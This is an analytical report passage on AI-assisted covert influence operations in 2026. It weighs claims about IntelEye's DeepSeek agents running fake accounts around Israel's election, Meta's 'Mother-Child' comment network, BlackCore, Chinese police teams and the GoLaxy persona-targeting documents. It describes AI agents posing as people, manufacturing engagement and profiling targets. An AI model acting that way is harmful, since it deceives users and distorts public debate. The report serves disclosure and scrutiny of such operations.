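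Other operators seem to have relied on people even when they used AI heavily. The August network aimed at Azerbaijan ran several fake news brands, each devoted to a single subject such as religion or criticism of the European Union. It produced AI-generated images and videos, but kept the operators and devices for each brand strictly separate so that discovery of one would be less likely to expose the rest. Meta linked this network to Azerbaijanis in Iran. It had linked the March network, also aimed at Azerbaijan, to Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany. Some of the March network's personas posed as members of the Azerbaijani diaspora in Russia.

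The network aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries used fake nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. Its operators took pictures of local people, added activist symbols and joined local activist groups on Facebook. They used AI to make polished graphics, promoted anti-Western themes and opposed African governments' ties with Israel.

### AI in Iran's wartime propaganda

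The United States and Israel began a major campaign of airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Less than two weeks later, David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters that the company had not yet seen significant new influence campaigns tied to the conflict. He said such operations "don't usually appear overnight", according to The Record.

Existing networks moved faster. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a July report by the US threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes an Iranian network known as Storm-2035. The network had been posting against the British monarchy and for Scottish independence, but within 24 hours of the first strikes it switched to openly pro-Iranian messages, including an AI-generated image of a destroyed American base. Recorded Future says it is the same network as the creators and amplifiers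 in Meta's March report, and notes that it stayed active after Meta's takedown. The accounts in the Clemson study also posted about Scottish independence before making the same switch, so they probably belong to the same operation.

The most visible Iranian propaganda was overt. A group called Explosive Media made animated videos in which Lego figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu act out Iranian versions of the war. The group told the New Yorker that AI let it produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Iranian diplomatic accounts posted AI-generated jokes and memes about American leaders, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted nearly a billion views of these accounts in 50 days. By comparison, 79,400 followers is a small audience, though readers can at least tell where an embassy's meme came from.

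Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, told RFE/RL that Iran often acts more covertly on Meta's platforms because Meta enforces its rules more aggressively than other companies do. This would explain why the network aimed at Americans posed as students and designers while Iran's diplomats posted under their own names.

AI also produced false evidence of Iranian victories. On 1 March, as Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, an AI-generated video circulated that showed the ship on fire and jets falling into the sea. PolitiFact reported that Iranian state media had shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35 fighter during the shorter war of June 2025. The Israeli company Cyabra found 47 fake accounts whose AI-generated videos of military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families drew more than 40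 million views. Hundreds of these videos seemed to come from only two or three prompts. A person with a video generator can mass-produce videos this way with little effort and without an autonomous AI agent.

A representative of Explosive Media admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", but the group says it is independent. Recorded Future found no proof that the state produced the videos directly, and concluded that the government probably hires or co-opts such groups. Suspicion of AI also led some people to dismiss genuine photographs of pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI-generated.

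Recorded Future concluded overall that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and larger in scale but did not change the strategy behind them. Its report covers January to June 2026, when the Iranian accounts described by the Times were active, but it describes no influence campaign run by agents. This is modest evidence against a major role for agents. Recorded Future worked from public material and warned that Iran's internet blackouts had left large gaps.

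In a policy brief that March, FDD (2026) wrote that agents able to act without human oversight had made synthetic disinformation easier to create than ever. The evidence it cited was an earlier Times count of more than 110 pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks. That count cannot show whether agents or people made and posted the deepfakes.

Iranian operators also kept using hosted American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published three weeks after the Times article, described an Iranian operation that the company called "Bogus Bylines". Langmoen reported in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake journalists and placed articles on news sites. They also generated comments that cast Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an unreliable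 ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

### Iran's response

Iran does not appear to have responded publicly to the claims about AI agents, though its mission to the United Nations does answer some American news stories. On 17 November, Iran's English-language state broadcaster, Press TV, published *Iran’s UN mission* (2026), in which the mission rejected reports about the country's water infrastructure and an alleged plan to use unconventional weapons in Washington as fabrications meant to justify further attacks on Iran. A government uninvolved with the fake accounts might have been expected to issue a similar denial, but it might also have seen no reason to draw attention to a two-month-old story.

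The closest thing to an official position on AI came a week later, when Gholamhossein Darzi, an Iranian envoy to the UN, complained about its use by the United States and Israel. He said technology should serve only peaceful purposes and should not become a means of aggression, domination or violating other states' sovereignty, according to Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026).

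## IntelEye and other Israeli operations

Iran did not comment, but IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, admitted to the Times that the company had let AI agents run fake accounts on real platforms. He denied that this was an influence campaign.

Former employees of NSO Group founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023. The US government blacklisted NSO, which makes Pegasus, spyware notorious for enabling human rights abuses. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, described IntelEye as a dark web monitoring company. An IntelEye co-founder had reportedly named Shalev Hulio, NSO's former chief executive, as an investor. Another IntelEye official told Gee that Hulio was not a shareholder but declined to elaborate.

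Gee also wrote that IntelEye, a private company, did "direct, offensive intelligence work", which means gathering information about other people rather than protecting a client's own systems. It had reportedly uncovered information at the Israeli government's request. This does not show that the government was involved with the fake accounts two years later.

### Where the two accounts differ

A US official told the Times that agents had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli election. Sellek's account, as reported by The Jerusalem Post, differs on several points.

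| Point | The Times and its US sources | Sellek |
|---|---|---|
| Where the accounts came from | Agents created them | IntelEye bought them |
| Number | Thousands | 10,000 bought, about 1,000 working |
| Model | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Activity | Posts for and against Netanyahu | Comments meant to boost engagement |
| Purpose | An influence campaign | Defensive research and testing |
| Result | Researchers called all four campaigns crude | Little success |

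The account numbers are the easiest to reconcile, since "thousands" can refer to the accounts IntelEye had acquired and "about 1,000" to those that did anything. The larger figure indicates the scale IntelEye was attempting, and the smaller one indicates how many accounts other users could have encountered. It is unclear why nine in ten accounts failed. The seller may have supplied dead accounts, the platforms may have blocked them, or the agents may have been unable to log in.

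The disagreement over whether agents created the accounts matters more, because account creation came first on the officials' list of stages that agents had handled. Both sides could be describing the same events. If agents gave bought accounts new names, pictures and biographies, an investigator who saw only the finished profiles might well say that agents had created them. Platforms could settle this with their sign-up records. IntelEye's agents could not have created accounts that existed before its project began, and a batch of 10,000 from one seller would probably share registration dates or network addresses.

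Sellek is fairly believable on this point. Buying fake accounts breaks platform rules just as registering them does, so he gained little by admitting to one and denying the other. His claims about purpose and success are less believable, because a company caught running a campaign would say the same things.

Both sides agree that IntelEye used DeepSeek and that agents controlled accounts on live social media. Walla also reports that the company confirmed using DeepSeek. IntelEye is therefore the best-supported case of agent use among the four campaigns. For the other three, the only public evidence that agents were involved is claims by unnamed people.

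### The defensive-research argument

There is a reasonable argument for IntelEye's defence. Hostile operators will use models that rarely refuse requests, and they do not label their accounts, so anyone building a detector has few confirmed examples to learn from. A company that runs its own agents knows which posts they wrote and which instructions produced them. IntelEye could also argue that a detector that worked in a simulation might fail on Instagram, because a simulated platform lacks the real one's defences and unpredictable users.

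Meta publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, which outside investigators can use. But these cover only the accounts' visible activity, not the prompts and agent logs that IntelEye would have. IntelEye's data could therefore help defenders, if they ever received it.

The argument is a weaker justification for joining an election debate. Sellek said the aims were to understand how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models and to improve detection of that misuse. A researcher can pursue much of the first aim without using a real platform, by giving a model the instructions and reading its output. Anthropic went further and had its model run whole campaigns on a mock platform with moderators. Improving detection is a better reason to use live accounts, but the accounts could have commented about football or cooking on pages that IntelEye controlled.

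A study needs strangers arguing about politics only if it measures how those strangers react. The only result Sellek reportedly gave, that the comments were not very successful at boosting engagement, concerns such reactions. A detection study would normally report how many accounts the platforms caught, how quickly, and what gave them away. But he may simply have been answering a reporter's question about impact, so his answer only hints that the study measured reactions rather than detection.

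The presence of posts both for and against Netanyahu counts somewhat in IntelEye's favour, because a client who wanted him to win would not normally pay for attacks on him. But a company preparing a product for future clients would want to show that its agents could argue either way, and an operator who wanted angrier arguments would post on both sides. Accounts with varied opinions also look more like a real population than a thousand accounts that all agree.

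Several kinds of document would help to separate research from a campaign or a product trial:

| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A protocol dated before the purchase | Which question IntelEye was asking, why it needed 10,000 accounts, and when it would stop |
| Instructions given to the agents | Whether they were told to test defences or to win arguments |
| Notice to the platforms, with a list of accounts | That defenders could study the activity and clean it up |
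| Results or a working detector | That the project produced something defensive |
| Contracts and payments | Whether a client had an interest in the election |

Sellek mentioned none of these in the reported statements. A company may have commercial reasons to keep its results private, so a missing paper would prove little. Failing to tell the platforms would be harder to excuse, because sending them a list of accounts takes almost no effort and is the most direct way to help them improve detection.

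IntelEye could have warned the platforms without spoiling the test by asking a handful of people at each one to keep the list confidential. Security companies have long used this approach. When a bank hires a team to try to break into its computers, a few managers agree to the limits in writing, while the staff who watch for intruders know nothing about the test.

Even a complete set of documents might not clear the company, because a project can be both research and influence. IntelEye's accounts, as Sellek describes them, would probably meet Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which makes no exception for a good motive. Whether they also amounted to an influence operation depends on whether the company was trying to shape opinion, and the agents' instructions would be better evidence of that than anything its founders say now.

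### People who did not agree to take part

According to the company, the users who encountered IntelEye's agents were subjects in an experiment. Some may have argued with a program, believing they were changing a fellow citizen's mind. Others who never read the agents' comments may still have been affected. Platforms tend to show a post to more people when it attracts comments, so the agents could influence which genuine posts people saw by choosing where to comment.

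Commenting on both sides does not cancel this out. If agents leave fifty comments praising Netanyahu under a post in one Facebook group and fifty attacking him under a post in another, the total is balanced, but each group sees a false majority. Both posts also draw attention away from posts on which no agent commented.

University researchers normally need people's consent for an experiment. An ethics board can waive this when the risk is small and the study would be impossible otherwise, usually on condition that the researchers tell participants the truth afterwards. This is difficult on social media, where nobody has a list of everyone who saw a comment. In an election, researchers would also have to tell people that a commenter was a machine before they vote, because the information is of no use to them afterwards.

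A defender of IntelEye could argue that its thousand accounts did very little harm, because nearly everyone ignored their comments, and that a tool that might catch a much larger campaign justified that harm. This defence depends on two facts that only others can confirm. The comments must have failed, which the platforms could check from their engagement data, and the tool must exist and be in use.

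### The second company

The Jerusalem Post mentions two private Israeli firms but describes only IntelEye. The second firm's name, its clients, the accounts it ran and any reply it made to the claims are not public.

The article's account of the Israeli campaigns is weaker because no one has named the company behind this one. Without a name, nobody can correct the officials' general statements about the campaign, such as that agents handled every stage, so those statements remain untested. They should be treated with some caution because in the only Israeli case where somebody could answer the officials, IntelEye's reply corrected, or at least complicated, what they had said about who created its accounts.

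Two other Israeli operations became public in the months before the article, and either might look like a candidate. One is a network that Meta removed in the first half of 2026. The other is the work of BlackCore, a company that French investigators had been pursuing since the spring. Both belong to an industry that was using AI well before AI agents became a common topic.

### From Stoic to "Mother-Child"

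In May 2024, OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* described five campaigns that the company had disrupted over the previous three months. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from Stoic, a commercial political firm in Israel. Stoic ran a network of fake social media accounts, and some of its posts accused American students protesting against Israel's war in Gaza of antisemitism.

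Michigan Public (2024) reported that the operators in the five campaigns used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, make cartoons and other images, and fix computer code. A chatbot can do these tasks, but people or ordinary scripts must then post the results online.

In a 2026 case, Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it linked to individuals in Israel. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, roughly three times the following of the Iranian network aimed at Americans, and about 32,500 followed at least one of the Pages. The operation combined these accounts with its own websites and a presence on TikTok and X.

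Its operators called their method "Mother-Child". The mothers were the main accounts, which posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and civic groups. The children were simpler automated accounts that commented on the mothers' posts. The operation connected them to an AI company's API, which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers.

For example, a mother account posing as a French news brand could publish a post about a mayoral candidate. A program would send the text to the AI service and request a dozen short reactions, which a dozen child accounts would post. These comments would lead the platform's ranking software to show the post to more people, some of whom would follow the mother account. Older bots were limited to stock phrases, but a language model can make each comment different and relevant to the post.

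The purpose was to gain reach without paying for it, and the network spent only about $100 on advertising. Meta's report describes another network, run by freelancers in France and Spain who were probably working for Russians, that spent about $21,400 on ads and had 184,200 followers on its Pages. The figures show that an operation can collect a large following with almost no advertising, but they do not prove that fake comments are better value than ads, because they measure different platforms and audiences.

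The 1,044 Instagram accounts could have contributed at most 1,044 of the 248,000 followers, or about 0.4%, because Meta counts each follower only once. The operators might still have bought followers from someone else.

Meta judged that the network was probably working for several distinct clients. The range of its campaigns supports this, since a single client is unlikely to have wanted them all, but a firm could sell the same method to several. In France, Britain and Australia, the network campaigned against immigrants and Muslims. It attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and took sides in party politics in Togo and Gabon. Before France's municipal elections of March 2026, it set up brands that criticised candidates and warned of the country's "Islamization". A small cluster of its bots commented on the New York mayoral race.

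Meta does not name a company, and this operation only superficially resembles IntelEye's. IntelEye had about 1,000 working accounts, and its agents also left comments to boost engagement. But Israel is not among the eight countries that Meta lists as targets, and the Israeli election is the only subject that the Times connected with IntelEye. The similar number of accounts is a coincidence, which is to be expected when many operations are about this size.

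### Meta's network and BlackCore

BlackCore is a closer match. In March 2026 Viginum, the French government service that detects foreign online interference, found a group of websites and social media accounts attacking the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates in the municipal elections. It named the operation Rokh Solis. One of the sites, blogdesophie.com, had a name that suggested a personal blog.

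Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, later said that technical work had led his staff to BlackCore, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). He said that the same methods appeared to have been used elsewhere and that it was still unclear who had commissioned the work in France. In September, The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) that BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola, and that the training included launching an influence operation under supervision.

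| Place | Meta's Israeli network | BlackCore, according to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| France | Criticised candidates before the 2026 municipal elections | Suspected of a smear campaign in the same elections |
| United States | Small cluster of bots in the New York mayoral race | Suspected of meddling in New York's 2025 municipal election |
| United Kingdom | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaign | Suspected of meddling in Scottish elections |
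| Togo | Partisan content | Suspected of operating there |
| Angola | Anti-government messages | Suspected of operating there; trained government employees |
| Gabon, Iran, Australia | Targeted | Not on Brillant's list |

Five shared places, including two specific city elections, are a lot for two unrelated Israeli operations in the same period. Angola fits least well, because it would be odd for a company training the government's staff to spread messages against that government. A firm with several clients might do so anyway, or the two findings may concern different times. The overlap is a good reason to ask Meta and Viginum to compare their technical evidence, but it is not enough for an attribution, and Meta's report does not name a company.

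Identifying BlackCore as the second company in the Times article requires a further inference. Reuters had already named BlackCore in connection with the French elections, so officials and reporters had little obvious reason to withhold the name in September. Meta's network also only partly matches the article's description of operators who downloaded a Chinese model and built agents on it. The network obtained its comments through an AI platform's API, which suggests a hosted model, although such platforms sometimes offer open-weight models too.

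### Who did the work

The stage-by-stage checklist gives different results for the Israeli cases. In the table, "officials" refers to the unnamed US officials' claim that agents handled every stage.

| Stage | IntelEye | The unnamed company | Meta's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People at the company | Unknown | Probably clients and operators |
| Obtaining accounts | Bought, says Sellek; agents, say officials | Agents, say officials | Unknown |
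| Building personas | Agents, say officials | Agents, say officials | Operators set up the brands; AI's share unknown |
| Writing posts | Agents; human approval unknown | Agents, say officials | AI wrote the comments; main posts unknown |
| Distributing and coordinating | Agents; human approval unknown | Agents, say officials | Automated, by script or agent |
| Adjusting to results | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

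IntelEye comes closest to an autonomous operation, because Sellek said that the company handed control of the accounts to agents. That could mean that the agents chose which posts to comment on, or only that they worked through a list an employee prepared each morning. A person might also have read a sample of the comments before they went out. If the project was research, IntelEye presumably has logs that would show how much the agents did on their own.

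The network Meta reported was heavily automated but did not necessarily use agents, since a fixed script could have handled the child accounts' one repetitive task. The mother accounts reflected the creative decisions about which country to target, which grievance to use and which newspaper to invent. Meta attributes the invented newspaper brands to the operators and does not report that software designed them.

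The training in Angola also suggests a reliance on human labour. BlackCore was teaching government employees to run an influence operation, with supervision, in a year when officials in Washington were describing campaigns that needed hardly any staff. A client might prefer to use its own people for secrecy or because it already pays them. Cheap AI agents would then supplement the staff, and someone would still have to choose their targets.

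## The Chinese campaign and the documents that bear on it

Almost as little is public about the Chinese campaign as about the unnamed Israeli company. The Times reported that investigators had traced it to a state-backed actor and that its agents ran on Chinese open-weight models. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* reports that US officials said China had experimented with the same basic approach as the others, and notes that details were limited. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* describes the audience, personas, themes and following of Iran's campaign, and the season and subject of IntelEye's. It doesn't give an audience, theme or size for China's, and dates it only to "in recent months", a phrase that covers all four campaigns.

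If "experimented" accurately reflects what the officials said, the campaign could have been small, perhaps fifty accounts running for a weekend, even if agents handled every stage. The operators may also have had no particular audience in mind, so the missing target may not be a gap in the reporting.

All four campaigns used Chinese models, so the use of a Chinese model does not show whether a fake account's operator is in China, Iran or Israel. Investigators needed other evidence to link this campaign to China, and they have not published it.

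"State-backed" is also a loose description in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a hybrid system in which for-profit firms supply much of the technology for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The industry grew because the Communist Party believed that controlling online debate took more technical capacity than its own institutions had. The campaign could therefore have been run by a police bureau or by a contractor working for a provincial government. Such a contractor might operate much like IntelEye, even though the Times distinguished the state-backed Chinese campaign from the "private" Israeli ones.

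### The search for a matching takedown

None of the nine influence networks in Meta's August report is of Chinese origin. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists China with Russia and Iran as the three leading foreign sources of covert influence operations. An earlier takedown included a Chinese network whose AI-generated personas promoted pro-Beijing messages in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, according to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*. The Chinese campaign's absence from the August report is weak evidence that it was small on Facebook and Instagram. Meta might instead have caught the accounts too late for the report, or removed them as ordinary fakes without investigating who ran them.

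AI companies have not described a matching campaign either. The two operations that OpenAI announced in October 2026 were Russian and Iranian, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases and does not list China among their origins. The closest link to China is a fake Malaysian news site, run by an Istanbul company, that republished Chinese state media stories with the source removed. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would normally see a campaign that ran on someone else's model, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they are not a complete list.

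It is harder to rule out a match on TikTok, X or Google. Companies usually identify a network in a takedown notice by its audience, subjects and size, but those details are missing for the Chinese campaign. One of these companies could have removed the accounts months ago without anyone outside being able to connect its notice with the Times article. Some removals become public only through a passing mention. In June 2026 OpenAI mentioned that X had apparently suspended, on its own initiative, some probably Chinese accounts that OpenAI was investigating for spreading a false story that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

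Neither the long reprint nor the summary of the Times article includes a reply from Beijing. A reply might resemble the response to an earlier accusation. After OpenAI's February report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quoted someone, apparently a Chinese official, who was "not familiar with what you mentioned", an answer containing nothing that later evidence could contradict.

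### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked company papers show in more detail what some people in China want to build. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University disclosed the existence of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. These were the Mandarin papers that Goldstein had fed to a language model on his own network. The university released nearly 400 pages the following month, according to its *Vanderbilt Institute of National Security to release GoLaxy documents* (2025), so other researchers can check the translations.

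Defense One (2025) reported that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. GoLaxy calls itself a private enterprise in the documents. The Record reported that the company also claims ties to military and civilian intelligence and that it employed nearly 1,000 people. Benson told the outlet that he was "very skeptical" when Goldstein first showed him the files.

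GoLaxy advertises that it gathers data and analyses public sentiment for Chinese businesses and the government. In the documents, it claims that it can also change public opinion on the government's behalf, according to a 2025 Times news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The product is called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The dispute is about whether GoLaxy influences public opinion as well as monitoring it.

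Lawfare's introduction to its podcast with the two researchers describes a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates "resilient personas". Suppose, as an invented example, that a retired teacher in Taichung, Taiwan, often complains online about power cuts. The system would collect her posts, infer that she distrusts the energy ministry, and create a persona likely to appeal to her, perhaps a shopkeeper who has lost a freezer full of stock. The shopkeeper would reply to her next complaint. If she answered that she blamed the power company and not the government, the system would add this to her profile and adapt the shopkeeper's next message.

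In an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson contrasted this approach with older election interference, which relied on generic bot messages and mass targeting. They thought the greater danger now was propaganda that enters everyday conversation unnoticed.

SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports Goldstein as saying that GoLaxy used models such as DeepSeek to create fake profiles, map networks of people and spread pro-Beijing narratives quickly. This is the closest link between the documents and the 2026 Times report. If he is right, a Chinese propaganda contractor was building on a Chinese open-weight model at least a year before that report. This does not show that GoLaxy had agents, since a fixed script could handle both the shopkeeper's replies and the comments in the Israeli "Mother-Child" network.

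### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the limits of a sales pitch

The researchers linked GoLaxy to operations around Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024. DeepSeek dates from 2023, so whatever GoLaxy did in Hong Kong involved older technology. DeepSeek released its first models only about two months before Taiwan voted, which would have left little time to build a campaign around them. The documents could be right about both the operations and the model even if the model played no part in the operations.

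GoLaxy denied the allegations when the Times reported on the documents in 2025, saying it had not built a bot network or worked on elections in Hong Kong or anywhere else. Unlike a reply of "not familiar", this denial is specific enough to be proved wrong. It conflicts with the leaked documents, but the documents could be genuine and the denial true if GoLaxy's salespeople claimed credit for work the company never did.

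A sales document is fairly good evidence of what a company thinks its customers want. It is weaker evidence that the product exists as described, and weaker still that anyone used it on a real population. Thomson, writing in The Register, quoted the researchers' translation of a passage in which GoLaxy said it could already follow political situations, choose targets in real time, produce high-quality content and counterattack rapidly. The passage lists these capabilities but gives no occasion on which GoLaxy used them.

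According to the same passage, the system "has already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments". This could mean that GoLaxy had influenced a foreign government. It could equally mean that Chinese departments had tried the product and liked it, which a company bidding for government work would want to mention.

Even sympathetic accounts differ on how much the documents establish. Goldstein and Benson wrote in their essay that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". The following May, in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) described it more cautiously as a firm that "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. The first phrase is about operations and the second about clients, but the second makes clear that the claim is GoLaxy's own. SC Media went further than either, reporting that GoLaxy was using AI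 to influence American politicians. A profile of a politician does not show that a company ran a campaign against them, since a company that sells monitoring would compile profiles anyway.

The article also quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who called GoLaxy's work a "next generation" phase of Chinese information operations. He was the founding director of the Vanderbilt institute that obtained the documents, so his view is informed but not independent.

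To show that the pitch led to a campaign, someone would have to find accounts that behaved as the documents describe. Nobody has published a set of GoLaxy accounts with their followers and replies.

### Status reports from the police

OpenAI's February 2026 report allows that kind of check on a different Chinese operation. The user linked to law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province were working on influence operations, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Together they ran thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

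Much of the work was harassment. OpenAI says the user claimed to have more than 100 tactics available. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. They provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also copied his profile dozens of times so that people searching for him would find a fake. An AI agent could probably file the complaints and clone the profiles, but it could not replace the plain-clothes officers who, the user said, put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and photographed them for use online.

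The drafts mention using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The report is still the closest public parallel to what officials told the Times seven months later, because it describes a Chinese state body testing Chinese models on its own machines. But the drafts do not mention using AI to open or run accounts.

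In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that China's strategy "emphasizes" locally run Chinese open-weight models, and cited its February report. The only basis it gave was the account of one user, whose claims about the models it had been unable to verify. The June statement and the February report therefore rely on the same evidence.

OpenAI found evidence supporting other claims in the drafts. The user wrote that the operation had launched a Japanese hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found this rare phrase on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, often on accounts created around that time. The user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". In 2024, OpenAI had linked a site with those words in its logo to Spamouflage, a Chinese network that Meta attributes to people associated with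 law enforcement.

The user's engagement figures are believable because they are unflattering. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. Someone exaggerating the results would probably have chosen a higher number, although 150 popular posts might have been enough to please a boss.

### Other Chinese cases and how many people they reached

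OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a second group of users besides those who wrote about data centres. They asked for comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. They ordered the comments in bulk and asked for a colloquial tone and character limits. One called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. Their vocabulary suggested a connection with the public security system, but OpenAI could not tell which institution they belonged to.

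| Activity | Who probably ran it | Size | Measured engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Law-enforcement teams | 300 operators in one province; over 50,000 posts by one unit | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments |
| The campaign against Takaichi, one of these operations | The same teams | Almost 200 accounts lost within days | At most 4 views per YouTube video and 108 per Pixiv meme; usually no engagement on X |
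| Data-centre comments | Private company with provincial clients | A set of X accounts; no count published | Little or none |
| Tariff comments and cartoons | Users with links to public security | X accounts; no count published | Little or none |

Low engagement suggests that the cartoons had little effect, but a threatening message can work even if only its target reads it. The police user claimed in drafts that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, and OpenAI warned against taking such claims lightly.

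The cases from 2025 look similar. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that June, probably came from China, though the ten included hacking and scams as well as influence operations. Graphika found Chinese content on subjects as varied as food insecurity in the United States, tariffs and a youth conference. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) notes that operators had a chatbot write documents describing how they ran an operation, and the descriptions matched what investigators saw online. The Diplomat argues that such records help investigators if the operators are caught, but that operators could otherwise use them to adjust their tactics in real time. AI would then be helping with the last of the six stages, adjusting to results, though people would still make the changes.

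The cases that OpenAI has published are also a biased sample, because they came to light only when somebody used an American chatbot. Even the police user, whose colleagues had their own models, was caught while getting help with paperwork. The companies' silence about the type of campaign that the Times described is therefore only weak evidence that such campaigns don't exist.

### How plausible the claim is

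A small Chinese trial of AI agents would not be surprising. Police teams already had thousands of fake accounts and, if the user's drafts are accurate, had tried Chinese models on their own machines, so they could have started a trial without buying much. They also had a reason to be interested, since employing 300 people in one province is expensive and hardly anyone shares their posts. GoLaxy's documents suggest that at least one contractor expected the state to pay for more automation.

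A large campaign that ran without people would be a much bigger departure. In the Chinese cases where investigators could see the work, somebody typed the requests, ordered the comments in batches and wrote up the results for a superior, though scripts may sometimes have done the posting. None of these cases shows a model opening accounts, choosing what to post and coordinating the replies on its own, and the only evidence for that part of the claim is the officials' statements.

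Beijing's use of contractors makes the claim about state backing plausible too, but leaves room for error. An investigator who traced agents to a company like GoLaxy might reasonably call them state-backed, even if the company was only preparing a demonstration for a prospective client.

The officials could settle some of this by releasing a few of the account names. OpenAI used just one unusual hashtag to connect a police officer's documents with posts on three platforms.

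## Whether the campaigns were the first of their kind

"First of their kind" could mean that the campaigns were the first influence operations to use AI, the first to use an open-weight model, the first in which a model decided what fake accounts did, or the first in which agents handled every stage. The officials made only the last claim, and only about agents built on Chinese models, but the headline could be read as making any of the four.

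### AI-written propaganda before 2026

These were not the first influence campaigns to use AI, and nobody in the Times article claimed they were. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* notes that Russia, Iran and China had each used at least rudimentary AI in campaigns aimed at American voters.

By 2023 the Chinese network Spamouflage was posting videos with AI-generated news anchors. The same year, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed Shadow Play, a set of at least 30 YouTube channels that had posted more than 4,500 video essays narrated by AI voices, many about China's supposed superiority over the United States. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that Shadow Play's videos drew 120 million views in total but failed to attract organic engagement. AI produced the material in both cases, but there is no sign that it ran the accounts.

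In mid-2023, researchers found more than a thousand Twitter accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams with text from ChatGPT, as one of the researchers recalled in The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs*. The accounts revealed themselves by posting ChatGPT's refusals to requests. Anyone checking the posts would have deleted those refusals, so even three years before the Times article, bots were probably posting text without human approval, though for fraud rather than politics.

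The article also contains a possible precedent. Kyle Chan told the reporters that people had misused agents from companies like OpenAI before, and that Iran had done so as early as August 2024. That month OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to Storm-2035, the Iranian network that later posted about Scottish independence. Its operators had used ChatGPT as an ordinary chatbot to write articles and comments, so if Chan meant this case, it is a weak precedent for agents. If he meant another case, Iran had already used agents two years earlier.

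### Open-weight models

An influence campaign in the 2024 US elections used an open-weight model. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives and only replied to other people's posts. They supported Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic senators and took sides in two Republican primaries, both of which their candidates lost. Many of their other replies were about sports such as hockey and baseball, probably as camouflage.

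The two Clemson University researchers linked the accounts through metadata and shared targets, according to RSN's *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*. They also searched for posts whose wording showed they were AI-generated. In May 2024 one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model that Eric Hartford had tuned to refuse fewer requests. Hartford had built versions of Dolphin on open-weight models from the French company Mistral.

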